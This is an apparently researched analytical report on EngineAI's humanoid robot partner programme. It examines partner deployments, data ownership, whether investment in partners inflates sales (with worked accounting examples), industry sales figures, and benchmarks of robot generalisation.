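The Chengdu result deserves credit that a download count would not have given it. But the warehouse, the only paying user in the table, scores nothing. The failure in Xi'an also scores nothing, although it might be the first sign that the software works only in the laboratory where it was written. A second crate size counts as much as a method that lets the robot lift anything on the pallet. If EngineAI ever used CoRunits to decide who gets money, teams would have a reason to split their work into many small additions.

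Reproducing a result also requires a threshold for success. If the laboratory's robot lifted the crate in 18 of 20 attempts and Chengdu's in 15, it would be unclear whether Chengdu had reproduced the result. Even if the two robots were equally reliable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. More attempts would settle this, but they take time on an expensive robot. EngineAI has not announced a required number of attempts or said who will verify results.

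Even so, CoRun addresses a weakness in robotics, where people often accept a video of one success on one machine as sufficient evidence. If EngineAI published the failed attempts along with the CoRunits, developers would be much better able to judge which software to trust.

### Duolun's traffic robots and Luxshare's factory

Zhao gave two examples of partners finding different jobs for the same hardware. Duolun Technology, a Nanjing company that makes driving-test and traffic-management systems, has adapted the T800 and PM01 to direct traffic, teach road safety and help keep children safe on the way to school. At a Luxshare factory in Suzhou, engineers connected the T800 to the plant's management system. The robot receives an order, walks to a pickup point, collects the materials and delivers them.

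Tao's report of the speech does not include the number of robots in either case, who paid for them, any results, or whether the work is a trial or permanent. Both companies are also shareholders in EngineAI. Besides Luxshare, Gasgoo lists Duolun's strategic investment arm among the investors in the April 2026 round.

Duolun has an even closer connection, a joint venture with EngineAI called Jiangsu Qing'an Robot. The two companies set it up on 18 March 2026, three weeks before the news of that round, with registered capital of 100 million yuan, according to AI云科技汇's *擎安机器人数据采集平台在南京建邺正式揭牌* (2026). Zhang Anqiang chairs both Duolun and the joint venture, which adapts and makes service robots for shops, cinemas, homes and city traffic. Its showroom also has robots that serve coffee and ice cream, although this work does not obviously need a humanoid.

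The best evidence of the size of this business is a risk notice that Duolun issued to investors on 26 October 2026, a month before Zhao presented the company as a model partner. Its shares had just risen by the daily limit three days in a row. Duolun said its robot business consists mainly of traffic-management applications and custom-made coffee robots, and contributes a tiny share of revenue and profit, according to 钛媒体's *3连板多伦科技：不涉及人形机器人核心本体的研发、生产* (2026). It expected no major effect on its 2026 results. The notice deserves more weight than a conference speech because a listed company can get into trouble for misleading investors.

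Luxshare has been cautious too, considering the robot industry to be at an early stage and expecting large-scale commercial use to take time, according to a 证券时报 headline. The work in Suzhou is still the stronger of the two examples, because factories already pay people to fetch materials, and the link to the management system means nobody has to give the robot each order by hand.

The T800 has to compete with simpler machines for this work. People's Daily described a factory in Foshan that can make 10,000 humanoids a year for the robot maker Leju. Wheeled automatic vehicles carry everything there, from screws to robot torsos, and workers take the parts out of automated cabinets. Since even a humanoid factory moves parts on wheeled vehicles, a humanoid in Suzhou has to do something the vehicles cannot, such as picking parts off ordinary shelves or climbing stairs, to be worth using. The number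 of loads it moves per shift, and how often a worker has to step in, would show whether it is worth using.

AgiBot, by comparison, is putting dozens of its G2 robots on phone-testing lines with the manufacturer Lens Technology, where they load and unload the test stations, according to 紫牛新闻's *智元与蓝思科技达成战略合作，部署手机测试产线柔性制造* (2026). This account is more specific than anything EngineAI has published about Suzhou, but it also leaves out the price and the results. Lens is also not an independent customer, since it makes robots for 启元 (Qiyuan), the consumer brand whose chairman, Peng Zhihui, is AgiBot's president.

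Such ties are natural in a young industry, since a company that already believes in humanoids is more likely to invest in a maker and to try its robots. A shareholder may also tolerate faults that an ordinary customer would not, which helps during development. But Duolun and Luxshare own shares in EngineAI, so they benefit as investors as well as users if their projects look successful. A repeat order from a company with no shares in EngineAI would be much better evidence of demand.

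### The data loop and who owns the data

Zhao also said that as more applications come into use, their operating data could help developers improve the robots and attract more partners. In this data loop, better robots would be used more widely and produce more data. AgiBot's Peng made a bolder version of the argument in April 2026, telling reporters that "the more robots are deployed, the faster the flywheel spins," according to the technology news site KrASIA. He expected the loop to start accelerating in 2026.

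The idea is appealing because robot training data is scarce. Language models learn from text that people have already written, but few recordings exist of robots handling physical objects. Yao Maoqing, who runs AgiBot's data company Maniformer, estimated that the world has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data. Yao sells data and so has an interest in describing it as scarce. But if the figure is roughly right, 250 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would match it in one year, although much of their data would repeat the same few movements.

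For the loop to turn, several things have to happen in order:

1. Customers keep enough robots at work, rather than in storage after a trial.
2. The robots record what they tried and whether it succeeded, including the moments when a person had to correct them.
3. The customer lets the recordings leave the site.
4. The recordings reach a team that can train on them, in a format that it can use.
5. Training makes the robots noticeably better, which is disputed for unfamiliar work.
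6. The improvement is large enough to win new customers.

If each of the six conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all six would hold only 26% of the time. In reality, each condition can be partly met, and success at one may help with another. But one weak condition can stop the loop however strong the rest are, and the makers have given little attention to the third.

In EngineAI's own inspection package, the robot marks faults as it finds them and sends its data to a cloud platform. The customer could claim this data because it owns the plant, the partner because it may have written the software, and EngineAI because it built the robot and perhaps runs the platform. Chinese law does not name a single owner. Since December 2022, national policy has distinguished between the rights to hold data, to process it and to sell products made from it, so the parties have to divide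 these rights by contract. EngineAI has not published the terms it will offer.

At Luxshare, the difficulty would be commercial secrecy. The company makes electronics for other brands, and video from its production lines could reveal their unannounced products. It might agree to share the robot's joint positions but not its camera footage, so developers would know how the arm moved but couldn't see what it was reaching for.

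Duolun's school-crossing robots raise a privacy question. China's Personal Information Protection Law limits the use of images from cameras in public places to public security, unless the people in them separately consent. It also treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to use it. These rules probably cover a robot's cameras. If they do, EngineAI could not train its models on video from outside a primary school without consent.

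The partner has its own reasons to withhold data. Much of what Flykor can sell is its knowledge of what goes wrong in a customer's building. If Flykor gave EngineAI all its recordings, EngineAI could use them to build a competing product. It has already built its own product for inspection. A stake in Flykor would give EngineAI some reason not to compete, but a clear contract would protect Flykor better.

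Makers can avoid most of these disputes by recording data in places built for the purpose. The Qing'an joint venture opened such a centre in Nanjing in August 2026, and Zhang said the centre would offer data collection, training and testing to robot companies across the industry. The more useful its recordings are, the less EngineAI needs data from customers, which weakens this part of the case for partners. Recordings from paid work would still have the advantage of including accidents and odd requests that nobody thinks to stage.

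### What Unitree and AgiBot open to developers

EngineAI's rivals want the same developers. Unitree provides a Python programming interface for running software on its G1 and H1 humanoids. AgiBot has concentrated more on data and tools. It has released recordings from real robots, including expert demonstrations and human corrections, and a simulator, Genie Sim 3.0, for testing software without a robot. Through another programme, AgiBot is giving outside innovators access to its hardware, its data and places to use the robots, according to Yicai Global.

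Developers also need to know how much of the robot they can control. A command such as "walk to the door" is easy to use, but a team that wants to invent a new way of walking has to control the force at each joint. Qiyuan plans to let professionals control joint movement and force, children program by dragging blocks on a screen, and ordinary owners describe a task in words, according to 数智前线's *当机器人遇上中国制造* (2026).

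EngineAI marketed the PM01 as fully open at its launch, but the movement data, model weights and interfaces it described in November 2026 are still plans. For now, a developer who wants recordings from real robots has more reason to start with AgiBot. AgiBot also has the larger fleet, having built its 10,000th robot by March 2026, and developers usually prefer to write for machines that many customers already own. Paying partners is one way for a smaller maker like EngineAI to offset that disadvantage.

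Makers also benefit from opening their robots to others. Shi noted that sharing tools helps more people learn a manufacturer's platform, and engineers tend to recommend what they know. Peng told reporters that the more participants an open system attracts, the easier it is to establish as the industry's de facto standard.

AgiBot also plans to work with the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source organisation, on common technical interfaces and joint testing for humanoids. Digital Huaxia already sells software that controls different brands of robot through one graphical interface, so that a bank or care home can set up a task without programming. Common interfaces would help Flykor, which now has to adapt its work to each maker's robots. EngineAI could use them to attract software written for its rivals' robots at little cost, but a partner it had paid to develop a use could just as easily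 sell that use on a Unitree robot.

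## The objection that investment can buy sales

A partner that takes money from EngineAI and its funds will need robots, and will probably buy them from EngineAI. Part of the investment would then come back to the company as revenue. These purchases would raise EngineAI's sales figures by the same amount whether or not the partner had a customer for the robots, such as a supermarket.

In November 2026, Wang Han, a partner at the investment firm Yaolin Capital, told Yicai Global that buying at market prices is a relatively healthy form of cooperation. If the two sides agreed on a purchase amount before the investment, Wang said, the investor is more likely to be using its money to drive sales. In the longer Chinese article by 第一财经, an unnamed interviewee first raises the possibility that some investments in the industry come with purchases attached, and Wang attributes this to a lack of real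 customers. Wang had seen the same thing among car industry suppliers, especially when the investors were companies rather than professional funds, and considers it a passing stage in the industry's development.

Neither article names a company that has made such a deal. Wang also mentioned more ordinary reasons for robot makers to invest now. Shares in young robotics firms have become cheaper, and some makers have raised more money than their own business needs.

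### Twenty robots and 10 million yuan

The numbers in this example are invented. A fund invests 10 million yuan in a partner, which buys 20 robots at 250,000 yuan each, or 5 million yuan in total. Each robot costs the maker 150,000 yuan to build, so the maker earns a gross profit of 2 million yuan on the order. The partner spends 1 million yuan a year on staff and repairs. If it finds customers, they pay 150,000 yuan a year for each robot's work.

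| Over three years, in millions of yuan | With paying customers | Without customers |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's investment | +10 | +10 |
| Payment to the maker for 20 robots | −5 | −5 |
| Staff and repairs | −3 | −3 |
| Payments from end customers | +9 | 0 |
| Partner's remaining cash | 11 | 2 |
| Maker's reported revenue from the order | 5 | 5 |

The maker reports 5 million yuan of revenue whether or not the partner finds customers. If the partner finds them, it ends up with 11 million yuan and can order more robots without more money from the fund. Otherwise, it has 2 million yuan and three-year-old robots in storage, and the maker will sell it nothing more unless somebody invests again. For such sales to grow by 50% a year, the funds would have to invest 15 million yuan in partners in the second year and 22.5 million in the third.

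The price is the same in both columns, so paying the market price does not by itself show that anyone wants the robots. An amount agreed in advance is more informative, but it can be innocent, since a company raising money to run a fleet of robots has to tell investors how many it plans to buy. It also matters a great deal whether the partner can cut its order if customers do not appear or has promised to take all 20.

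Who loses money on the failed version depends on who supplied the fund. If the maker put in 4 million of the 10 million yuan and spent 3 million building the robots, it gets 5 million back from selling them. It has 2 million yuan less cash than it started with but reports a gross profit of 2 million. When it eventually writes off its stake, it records an investment loss, separately from sales. If others supplied the whole 10 million, the maker is 2 million better off and the fund's investors bear the loss. In Henan's case, those would be public investors.

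A fund manager would have little reason to agree to this unless its owner also held shares in the maker. Suppose stock market investors value the maker at ten times its annual revenue. The order then adds 50 million yuan to the maker's value. On paper, a founder with 30% gains 15 million and a state fund with 5% gains 2.5 million. The state fund would still be worse off if it had supplied the 10 million yuan, since it would lose up to 8 million of that. Huirong therefore has a financial reason to refuse deals that might suit a founder.

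Revenue matters most to a maker just before it lists. Gasgoo's *Robot "IPO Wave" Hits the Brakes* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Chinese regulators were becoming stricter with humanoid makers. Applicants reportedly stood a better chance if they could show recurring revenue, shrinking losses or real innovation, although regulators had published no new rules. EngineAI is reportedly preparing to list, so a few large orders from partners would be very useful to it.

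### What the maker's accounts would reveal

An auditor would find nothing false in either version of the example, because the partner signed a contract, took delivery and paid. According to Unitree's prospectus (2026), the company's auditor treated revenue as one of the main risks in the accounts and checked samples of contracts, delivery records and customers' receipts. It also wrote to and visited a sample of customers. These checks are good at catching invented customers but less suited to finding out where a real customer got its money.

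Rules on related parties are more helpful. Accountants treat two companies as related if one controls the other or has significant influence over it, which they normally presume when it holds at least 20% of the other's votes. The maker then has to disclose the relationship, the value of its sales to the partner and any unpaid balance.

The maker may also have to remove some of the sale from its accounts. If it controls the partner, the two count as one group, and the group has no revenue from the robots until an outsider pays for them. If the maker owns 30% and has significant influence, the partner is an associate company. The maker then removes its own share of the profit on robots that the partner still holds:

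30% × (5 million − 3 million) = 0.6 million yuan

In Chinese group accounts, the maker does this by deducting 30% from both the revenue and the cost of the sale, which leaves 3.5 million yuan of revenue. It can recognise the deferred profit later, as the partner resells the robots or wears them out.

| Who owns the stake in the partner | Revenue the maker reports while the partner holds the robots |
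|---|---|
| The maker, with 60% and control | 0 |
| The maker, with 30% and significant influence | 3.5 million yuan |
| A separate fund, with 30%, partly financed by the maker | usually 5 million yuan |
| An unrelated investor | 5 million yuan |

A separate fund usually avoids the removal because of how the rules count stakes. Under IAS 28, the international standard on associates, a group adds up the shares that it and its subsidiaries own, and ignores those owned by its other associates. Suppose the maker supplies 40% of a fund that an independent manager runs, and the fund owns 30% of a partner. The fund is at most an associate of the maker, so its stake does not make the partner one too, even though the maker has an indirect interest of 12%. The partner could still count as an associate if the maker had a seat on its board.

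EngineAI's pledge may work in this way, since Zhao named outside funds as co-investors. Outside funds bring more money and a second opinion on each deal, so the arrangement is not suspicious in itself. But it could let EngineAI report its sales to partners at full value.

A tied deal could also fall under the rule that a seller that pays its customer must subtract the payment from revenue, except for the fair value of whatever it receives in return. If the maker itself paid 10 million yuan for shares worth 7 million, in the same negotiation as the robot order, the extra 3 million would be a hidden discount and revenue would fall to 2 million. The rule is hard to apply because nobody can value shares in a five-person start-up with much confidence.

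State ownership makes some links harder to see. China's related-party standard does not treat two companies as related merely because the state controls both. EngineAI's state shareholders probably hold minority stakes, so a state-owned factory in Henan could buy EngineAI's robots without appearing as a related party, unless a shareholder with significant influence over EngineAI also controlled the factory.

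Hong Kong's listing rules would require more disclosure. A robot maker's draft Hong Kong prospectus (2026) gives its sales to Han's Laser, an industrial equipment company and one of its major shareholders. They were 12.6 million yuan in 2022, 16.7 million in 2023 and 16.1 million in 2024. The maker proposed annual caps of 30, 40 and 60 million yuan for the next three years, and asked for a waiver of the usual announcement and vote by independent shareholders. Investors can see that these sales stopped growing in 2024 and that the maker wants room to nearly quadruple them, though Han's Laser may well have a use for the robots.

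A company listing in Hong Kong must also state whether any shareholder with more than 5% has an interest in one of its five largest customers. If Huirong owned more than 5% of EngineAI and had invested in one of those customers, the prospectus would have to disclose the connection.

### Who buys humanoid robots

The objection is most serious if makers have few other customers. Three Chinese makers have published figures for 2025, though they count different things.

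| Maker | Humanoids in 2025 | Revenue | Average per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | more than 5,500 | 868 million yuan from humanoids | about 158,000 yuan |
| UBTECH | 1,079, full-size only | 820 million yuan from these robots | about 760,000 yuan |
| AgiBot | more than 5,100 | 1.1 billion yuan for the whole company | cannot be calculated |

Unitree's customers paid for what they bought. In 2025 Unitree collected 1.83 billion yuan from sales of all its products, against revenue of 1.70 billion. Sales tax and advance payments explain part of the difference. At the end of the year customers owed it 62 million yuan, less than 4% of revenue. Buyers outside mainland China accounted for 44% of revenue from its main business, and few of them are likely to depend on Chinese industrial policy.

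Unitree's own investments cannot explain those sales either. Its stakes in associate companies were worth only 4.8 million yuan at the end of 2025, and it did not announce its joint investment programme with the venture capital firm HongShan until autumn 2026. The 2025 figures therefore show roughly what a leading maker could sell before it began investing in partners on a large scale.

The growth continued in 2026 but slowed. Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it rose by 49% to about 1.15 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Makers worldwide shipped about 19,100 humanoids in those six months. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter alone, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

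#### Research and education

Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Gasgoo's report on the company's prospectus. Commercial and consumer uses accounted for 17.4% and industry for about 9%. If industry's share had stayed at 9% for the whole year, industrial revenue would have been 78 million yuan, or roughly 500 robots at Unitree's average price.

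Shanghai University is a typical research buyer. It paid 2.36 million yuan for an embodied AI robot platform, in a package that included Unitree's G1 EDU and Galaxea's R1 Pro. The university has a real use for these machines because its researchers need robots to study. But a laboratory does not need a robot to do a job more cheaply than a worker, and it rarely needs as many as fifty robots.

The university bought the package from a Shanghai technology company, not from Unitree. Intermediaries like this make it harder to identify the final users. When a dealer in China buys robots outright, Unitree counts the revenue when the dealer signs for them. If the dealer sells them on commission, Unitree waits until the dealer reports a sale. Both methods are normal, but with outright purchases, robots in a dealer's warehouse already count as sold.

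Unitree also names leading technology companies among its research customers, and some such buyers are developing robot software with investors' money. Robotics companies raised 121.7 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, according to Gasgoo. If they spent 1% of that on humanoids, they would buy 1.2 billion yuan's worth, more than Unitree sold in all of 2025. Investment can therefore support sales across the industry even if no deal includes an agreed purchase. An August commentary in 钛媒体 compared makers of humanoids to people selling shovels in a gold rush. The makers can do well for as long as investors keep funding their customers' development work.

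#### Entertainment and rental

A rental company buys a robot and hires it out for weddings, shop openings and trade fairs. It has real customers who pay for each event, so it can recover the robot's price quickly while the robot is a novelty. That income is at risk once many rental companies own robots and the public is used to seeing them perform. Unitree warned in its prospectus that a decline in short-term demand, such as rental, could lead to price competition among makers.

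The use of humanoid robots for entertainment was still growing in autumn 2026. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's summary of Counterpoint's research. Some of these robots may do useful work, such as guiding visitors, but venues may buy others mainly to attract a crowd. Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, judged that most were still "performative rather than functional".

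Consumers are a newer group of buyers. TechNode reported in June 2026 that UBTECH's consumer brand took more than 3,000 orders for a lifelike companion robot in eight days. Gasgoo's *UBTECH Steps Up Overseas Push, Secures Over 50 Million Yuan* (2026) reported that in September UBTECH had overseas orders of more than 50 million yuan for this robot and a service humanoid. Orders are weaker evidence than deliveries because customers may cancel them, but households spend their own money, which makes them about as independent as a robot maker's customers can be.

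#### State-funded data centres

Chinese cities have been building centres where people operate robots to record training data. In November 2025, UBTECH won a contract worth 159 million yuan for one in Zigong, Sichuan. That equals almost a fifth of UBTECH's revenue from full-size humanoids that year.

Shao Tianlan, who runs the robotics company Mech-Mind, publicly questioned such sales in September 2026, along with sales to leasing firms and related companies. Gasgoo noted that no regulator had publicly endorsed his allegations, and Mech-Mind may compete with some of the companies he had in mind. His concern is still reasonable, because a data centre needs buyers for its recordings, and many likely buyers are robot developers that themselves depend on investors' money.

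A city may also order robots partly to attract a factory or to support a company whose shares it owns. These orders bring in revenue like any other sale, and the city's data may prove valuable, but its purchases depend on next year's budget as well as on how well the robots work.

#### Factories, warehouses and shops

UBTECH has the best claim to industrial sales. Its customers use its Walker robots in car making, logistics, electronics and other industries, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Sales of full-size models rose from three in 2024 to 1,079 in 2025. Based on the article's growth figures, 2024 revenue from these robots was about 36 million yuan, or 12 million each. That price is implausible, so the category probably includes other work. The 2025 average of 760,000 yuan per robot may also include more than the robot itself.

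Xinhua gives examples of robots doing ordinary commercial work. Galbot's robots sort medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies, and Galaxea is working with JD.com on warehouse sorting and shelving. The Galaxea robot that picked and packed orders at the conference Xinhua described had wheels. Its success would support the case for embodied AI in general more than the case for walking robots like EngineAI's.

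AgiBot's figures are the least conclusive. Its revenue rose by 1,650% in 2025 to 1.1 billion yuan, Yicai Global (2026) reported, and chairman Deng Taihua plans to reach 10 billion in 2027. That would require tripling revenue two years in a row. Deng announced the target without breaking it down by type of customer, but research laboratories alone are unlikely to provide that much revenue.

A modest amount of partner spending could greatly increase EngineAI's sales. If partners spent a tenth of the 1 billion yuan on T800s at the starting price, they would buy about 555 robots, more than half the number of full-size humanoids that UBTECH sold in 2025. EngineAI has published no comparable sales figures.

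### Sales to shareholders

In most documented cases in this industry where an investor is also a customer, the customer has invested in the maker, which is the reverse of the example. The maker's money therefore does not pay for the order. Duolun and Luxshare, EngineAI's two model partners, are both customers that have invested in EngineAI.

Unitree has a similar link with China Mobile, the state-owned phone company. In July 2025 a China Mobile subsidiary awarded Unitree about 46 million yuan of a contract for humanoids and related equipment, equal to roughly 5% of Unitree's humanoid revenue for the year. A China Mobile fund, listed as a shareholder in Unitree's prospectus, bought its stake at about the same time. But AgiBot won 78 million yuan in the same round of purchasing, which suggests that China Mobile wanted humanoids for its own reasons, not simply to support a company it part-owned.

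More large customers may follow. When Unitree sold shares to the public in August 2026, the investment arms of an oil company, a power grid company and China Telecom each bought 136 million yuan of shares through a category for large companies that have, or hope for, a business relationship with Unitree. All three groups could use robots to inspect their sites. Any orders they place will be harder to interpret than orders from a company that owns no Unitree shares.

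A shareholder's order can still mislead. If a customer owns 10% of a maker and overpays for its robots by 1 million yuan, the customer loses 900,000 yuan after counting its share of the maker's extra profit. The customer could recover many times that amount if the revenue raised the maker's valuation. There is no evidence of this in the known cases, but the prices and results that would rule it out are not public.

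### Sharing the first customer's risk

Supporters of investment in partners can reply that early markets often need a supplier to share the first customer's risk. The first factory to use a humanoid pays for mistakes that later factories learn from. It also knows less than the maker about how often the robot fails. If the maker will not risk any of its own money, the factory may reasonably question why it should risk its own.

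Suppose a factory is considering buying 20 robots for 5 million yuan. The robots have a 50% chance of working well enough to save it 8 million and a 50% chance of saving nothing. The expected saving is 4 million, so the factory declines. Now the maker offers to refund 3 million if the robots fail. The factory can expect 5.5 million in savings and refunds, so it buys. The maker receives 5 million, spends 3 million on building the robots and expects to refund 1.5 million, which leaves it with 0.5 million. Both companies can expect to gain from a sale that would not otherwise have happened, and the maker has more reason to fix any faults because failure would cost it 3 million.

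The refund depends on how well the robots work, whereas a purchase agreed in return for an investment goes ahead regardless. A maker that has promised refunds must also set aside the amount it expects to return, so it cannot report the full 5 million at once, as it often can with the tied purchase. It would accept the lower revenue if it cared most about customers, but would be tempted not to if it cared most about its next financing round.

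However, a small developer needs money to pay its engineers before it has anything to sell, and a promise to take back the robots does not provide it. It therefore makes sense for EngineAI to invest in the partner's development and also lend it the robots, or let it return them for a refund, until it has a customer.

### Evidence that would tell the two situations apart

| Evidence | The partner has found demand | The investment is buying the sale |
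|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The partner can reduce its order or choose another maker's robots | The partner must buy a minimum number from one maker |
| The robots six months later | At customers' sites, working most days | In storage or on display |
| The partner's income | Mainly from customers with no stake in the maker or partner | Mainly from investors and public grants |
| The next order | Paid for out of income | Follows another investment |

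Income from independent customers is the most informative of these measures, and it can be compared directly with costs. In the example, customers paid the successful partner 9 million yuan over three years, while it spent 8 million on robots, staff and repairs. A young company may spend more than it earns for some time, so one year of losses would prove little. But if its independent income stayed near zero while its robot orders grew, investment would be the only plausible source of money for those orders.

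The contract terms would be useful before any results exist. EngineAI could publish a standard agreement stating that partners need not buy its robots in return for investment. It could also report each year how much of its revenue came from companies in which it or its co-investors held shares. Neither step would require it to reveal customers' names or the prices they paid.

EngineAI may already be able to measure how much the robots are used. If its other products send data to the cloud as its inspection package does, the company could add up the hours its partners' robots work for paying customers and compare the total with the number of robots it has sold them.

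## The objection that robots cannot yet handle unfamiliar work

A partner can find a willing customer and still fail, because the robot may work only in the place where the partner trained it. For example, it might start dropping things when a supplier changes its boxes or when the customer moves it to a second warehouse with different shelves. Generalisation means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. According to this objection, weak generalisation is the main limit on humanoids, and money for partners may not fix it.

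A partner's costs would rise if its robots had to be retrained for each new site. In the earlier example, a team spent 1 million yuan preparing the T800 to fetch parts and sold 50 robots, so the adaptation cost 27 yuan per robot per working day. That figure is correct only if the same software works at every site. If the 50 robots went to 50 different customers and each site needed another 100,000 yuan of retraining, the retraining would add 133 yuan per robot per working day. With ten robots at each site, it would add only 13 yuan. Retraining would therefore add most to the cost of serving small, scattered customers, the ones Zhao Tongyang says EngineAI cannot reach alone.

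Weak generalisation is also why EngineAI needs partners to adapt its robots, since a robot that could do any job on request would need very little adaptation. The disagreement is about how much work each new site takes and whether paying partners will reduce it.

### Wang Xingxing's forecasts

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said the company's robots were still less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from their "ChatGPT moment"* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He added that robots' difficulty in adapting to new situations was holding back the industry, and that their movements can go wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres.

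Wang defined the breakthrough as a robot that can be put in an unfamiliar place, such as a home, and handle about 80% of tasks from spoken or written instructions alone. He expected this to take two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest. At the same conference in 2025, he had expected a breakthrough within five years, so his slowest forecast moved from 2030 to 2036 in one year.

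Tao reported that on 4 November Wang called 2027 a likely tipping point for the robotics industry and its AI models. On 17 November Wang said that recent advances suggested a tipping point could come soon. Even his fastest forecast in August pointed to the second half of 2028, so either he had become more optimistic in eleven weeks or he meant a smaller change than the one he described in August. Tao's article does not define the tipping point.

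The August forecast is more useful because other people can check it. It also went somewhat against Wang's interests, since he sells robots and Unitree's shares had begun trading only the day before.

The 80% threshold suits household help better than most of the jobs EngineAI's partners would do. A robot that succeeded at each step 80% of the time would finish a ten-step job only 11% of the time. Manufacturers usually want a robot that does very few tasks and almost never fails. A partner could therefore build a business well before Wang's breakthrough if it found enough customers who needed nearly the same job done.

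### Xiaomi's nut-fastening station

Xiaomi has tried this in its car factory, where a humanoid works at a nut-fastening station. In March 2026 the company reported a success rate of 90.2% over a three-hour autonomous run, with one cycle every 76 seconds. Within a few months it reported 98%, one percentage point below the human level, according to Christa in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*.

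Three hours at that pace is about 142 cycles, so the robot failed about 14 times in the March run. The table applies the success rates to an eight-hour shift of 379 cycles.

| Success rate | Failures in a shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% (robot, March) | 37 | 13 minutes |
| 98% (robot, later) | 8 | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 99% (human level) | 4 | 2 hours 7 minutes |

If a worker took two minutes to fix each failure, the robot would have taken up 74 minutes of that worker's shift at the March failure rate and 15 minutes at the later rate. One worker could look after six robots at most at the March rate, and about 30 at the later one.

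Christa noted that Xiaomi had not disclosed the number of cycles behind the 98%, its definition of an error, or how it counted cycles that needed rework or human help. To distinguish 98% from 99% with reasonable confidence when comparing the robot with workers, Xiaomi would need about 2,300 cycles from each, or 49 hours of work apiece. The improvement since March is much larger and so easier to establish. But if workers often had to help the robot, it would be less useful than one that reached 98% unaided.

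Xiaomi also reported about 90% on sorting side panels for centre consoles and returning parts containers, two jobs with parts that are harder to grasp. Flexible or irregular parts change position and shape as the robot handles them, so no two grasps are quite alike. This makes the jobs a modest test of generalisation, and the robot did worse on them than on nuts.

These figures suggest that engineers can make a humanoid fairly reliable at one familiar job in a few months, but they don't measure how Xiaomi's robot would perform in another factory. Xiaomi owned the factory, so its engineers could stay beside the robot and change the station to suit it. A partner selling to an outside customer would have less freedom to do this.

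### New objects, rooms and tasks

Xiaomi's researchers measured generalisation more directly. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a new robot foundation model, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. In one simulated test, the researchers trained it on ten tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each, then changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and ran 500 attempts in each condition.

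| What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing important | 75.6% |
| Colours, textures and backgrounds | 62.6% |
| The way the instruction expressed the goal | 55.8% |
| The category of object | 53.0% |
| The task now needed common sense | 48.4% |

The model's success rate fell by 13 to 27 percentage points, depending on the change. A different background alone raised the failure rate from about a quarter to more than a third, and that is about the smallest change a partner could expect between two shops.

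Unfamiliar tasks are harder still. In a set of simulated kitchens, the same model completed 80.2% of single-step tasks and 57.1% of longer tasks that it had seen in training. It completed 32.1% of longer tasks that combined familiar steps in new ways. The previous best was 14.9%, so the field is improving quickly from a low level. In another simulated benchmark, the model completed under 4% of the tasks that tested open-ended instructions, though this was the best result of the ten models compared.

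Tests on real robots take longer and often produce lower scores. The top model in RoboChallenge, a public test of 30 everyday tasks on physical robots, had a success rate of 50.33% in January 2026, China Daily (2026) reported. It came from the Hangzhou start-up Spirit AI.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, ran a much larger comparison for Robbyant, an embodied AI company belonging to Ant Group. Their benchmark has 100 tabletop tasks. For each task and type of robot, the team trained the models on 130 demonstrations and then gave each model 15 attempts of up to three minutes, for a reported total of 22,500 attempts. The best version of the team's model, LingBot-VLA, succeeded 16.9% of the time on average.

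LingBot-VLA scored only 16.9% even though the team had trained it on every task and tested it on the same physical robots, varying only the positions and angles of the objects. The score therefore reflects how hard the tasks were as well as how badly the model generalised, and it is not directly comparable with Xiaomi's 98%.

Success rates also vary widely between tasks, which the average does not show. On one type of robot, LingBot-VLA completed one task in all 15 attempts and others in 14, but it never completed dozens more. A partner can choose which jobs to sell. If it can find out cheaply which ones a robot already does well, it can look for customers who need those, and a loan of a T800 would help it find out.

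Simulation can make a robot seem more reliable than it is. LingBot-VLA succeeded 87% of the time on 50 simulated tasks, even with random lighting, clutter and table heights, compared with 17% on physical robots. The simulated tasks were different from the physical ones, so the gap is not purely due to the difference between simulation and reality. But a partner that had seen only the simulated results would have had little warning of the low success rate on physical robots.

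### EngineAI's technical answer

Chief technology officer Li Liyun introduced EngineAI's design, called Awaken, at the August conference. It divides the robot's intelligence into five layers, from fast to slow, which 网易 lists as follows:

| Layer | Function |
|---|---|
| S1 | Instinctive reflexes |
| S2 | Motion control |
| S3 | Reasoning about the task |
| S4 | Collective learning |
| S5 | Self-evolution |

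The first three layers turn an instruction into movement. If a T800 had to fetch a box, S3 would work out which box and where to take it, S2 would control the walking and lifting, and S1 would react if someone bumped into the robot. S4 and S5 work over a longer period and are meant to let the whole system keep improving on real robots.

Awaken runs its heavy reasoning twice a second and its motion control 100 times a second, according to 翁 (2026) in *众擎全栈升级，WRC全球首发“仿人脑”具身智能引擎EngineAI Awaken*. The robot can send 50 movement commands between decisions. This separation is necessary because a large model responds too slowly to keep a two-legged robot balanced. If the T800 behaved like a weight balanced 90 centimetres above the ground, a slight uncorrected lean would nearly triple in half a second.

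Other makers have similar designs. LimX Dynamics, another Shenzhen company, runs its three layers at about 1, 50 and 1,000 times a second, according to *“具身大脑”开启人形机器人下一程* (陈存 and 杨鹏岳, 2026). Layers like these keep a robot on its feet while it plans, but they don't by themselves help it recognise an unfamiliar box or work out how to hold one.

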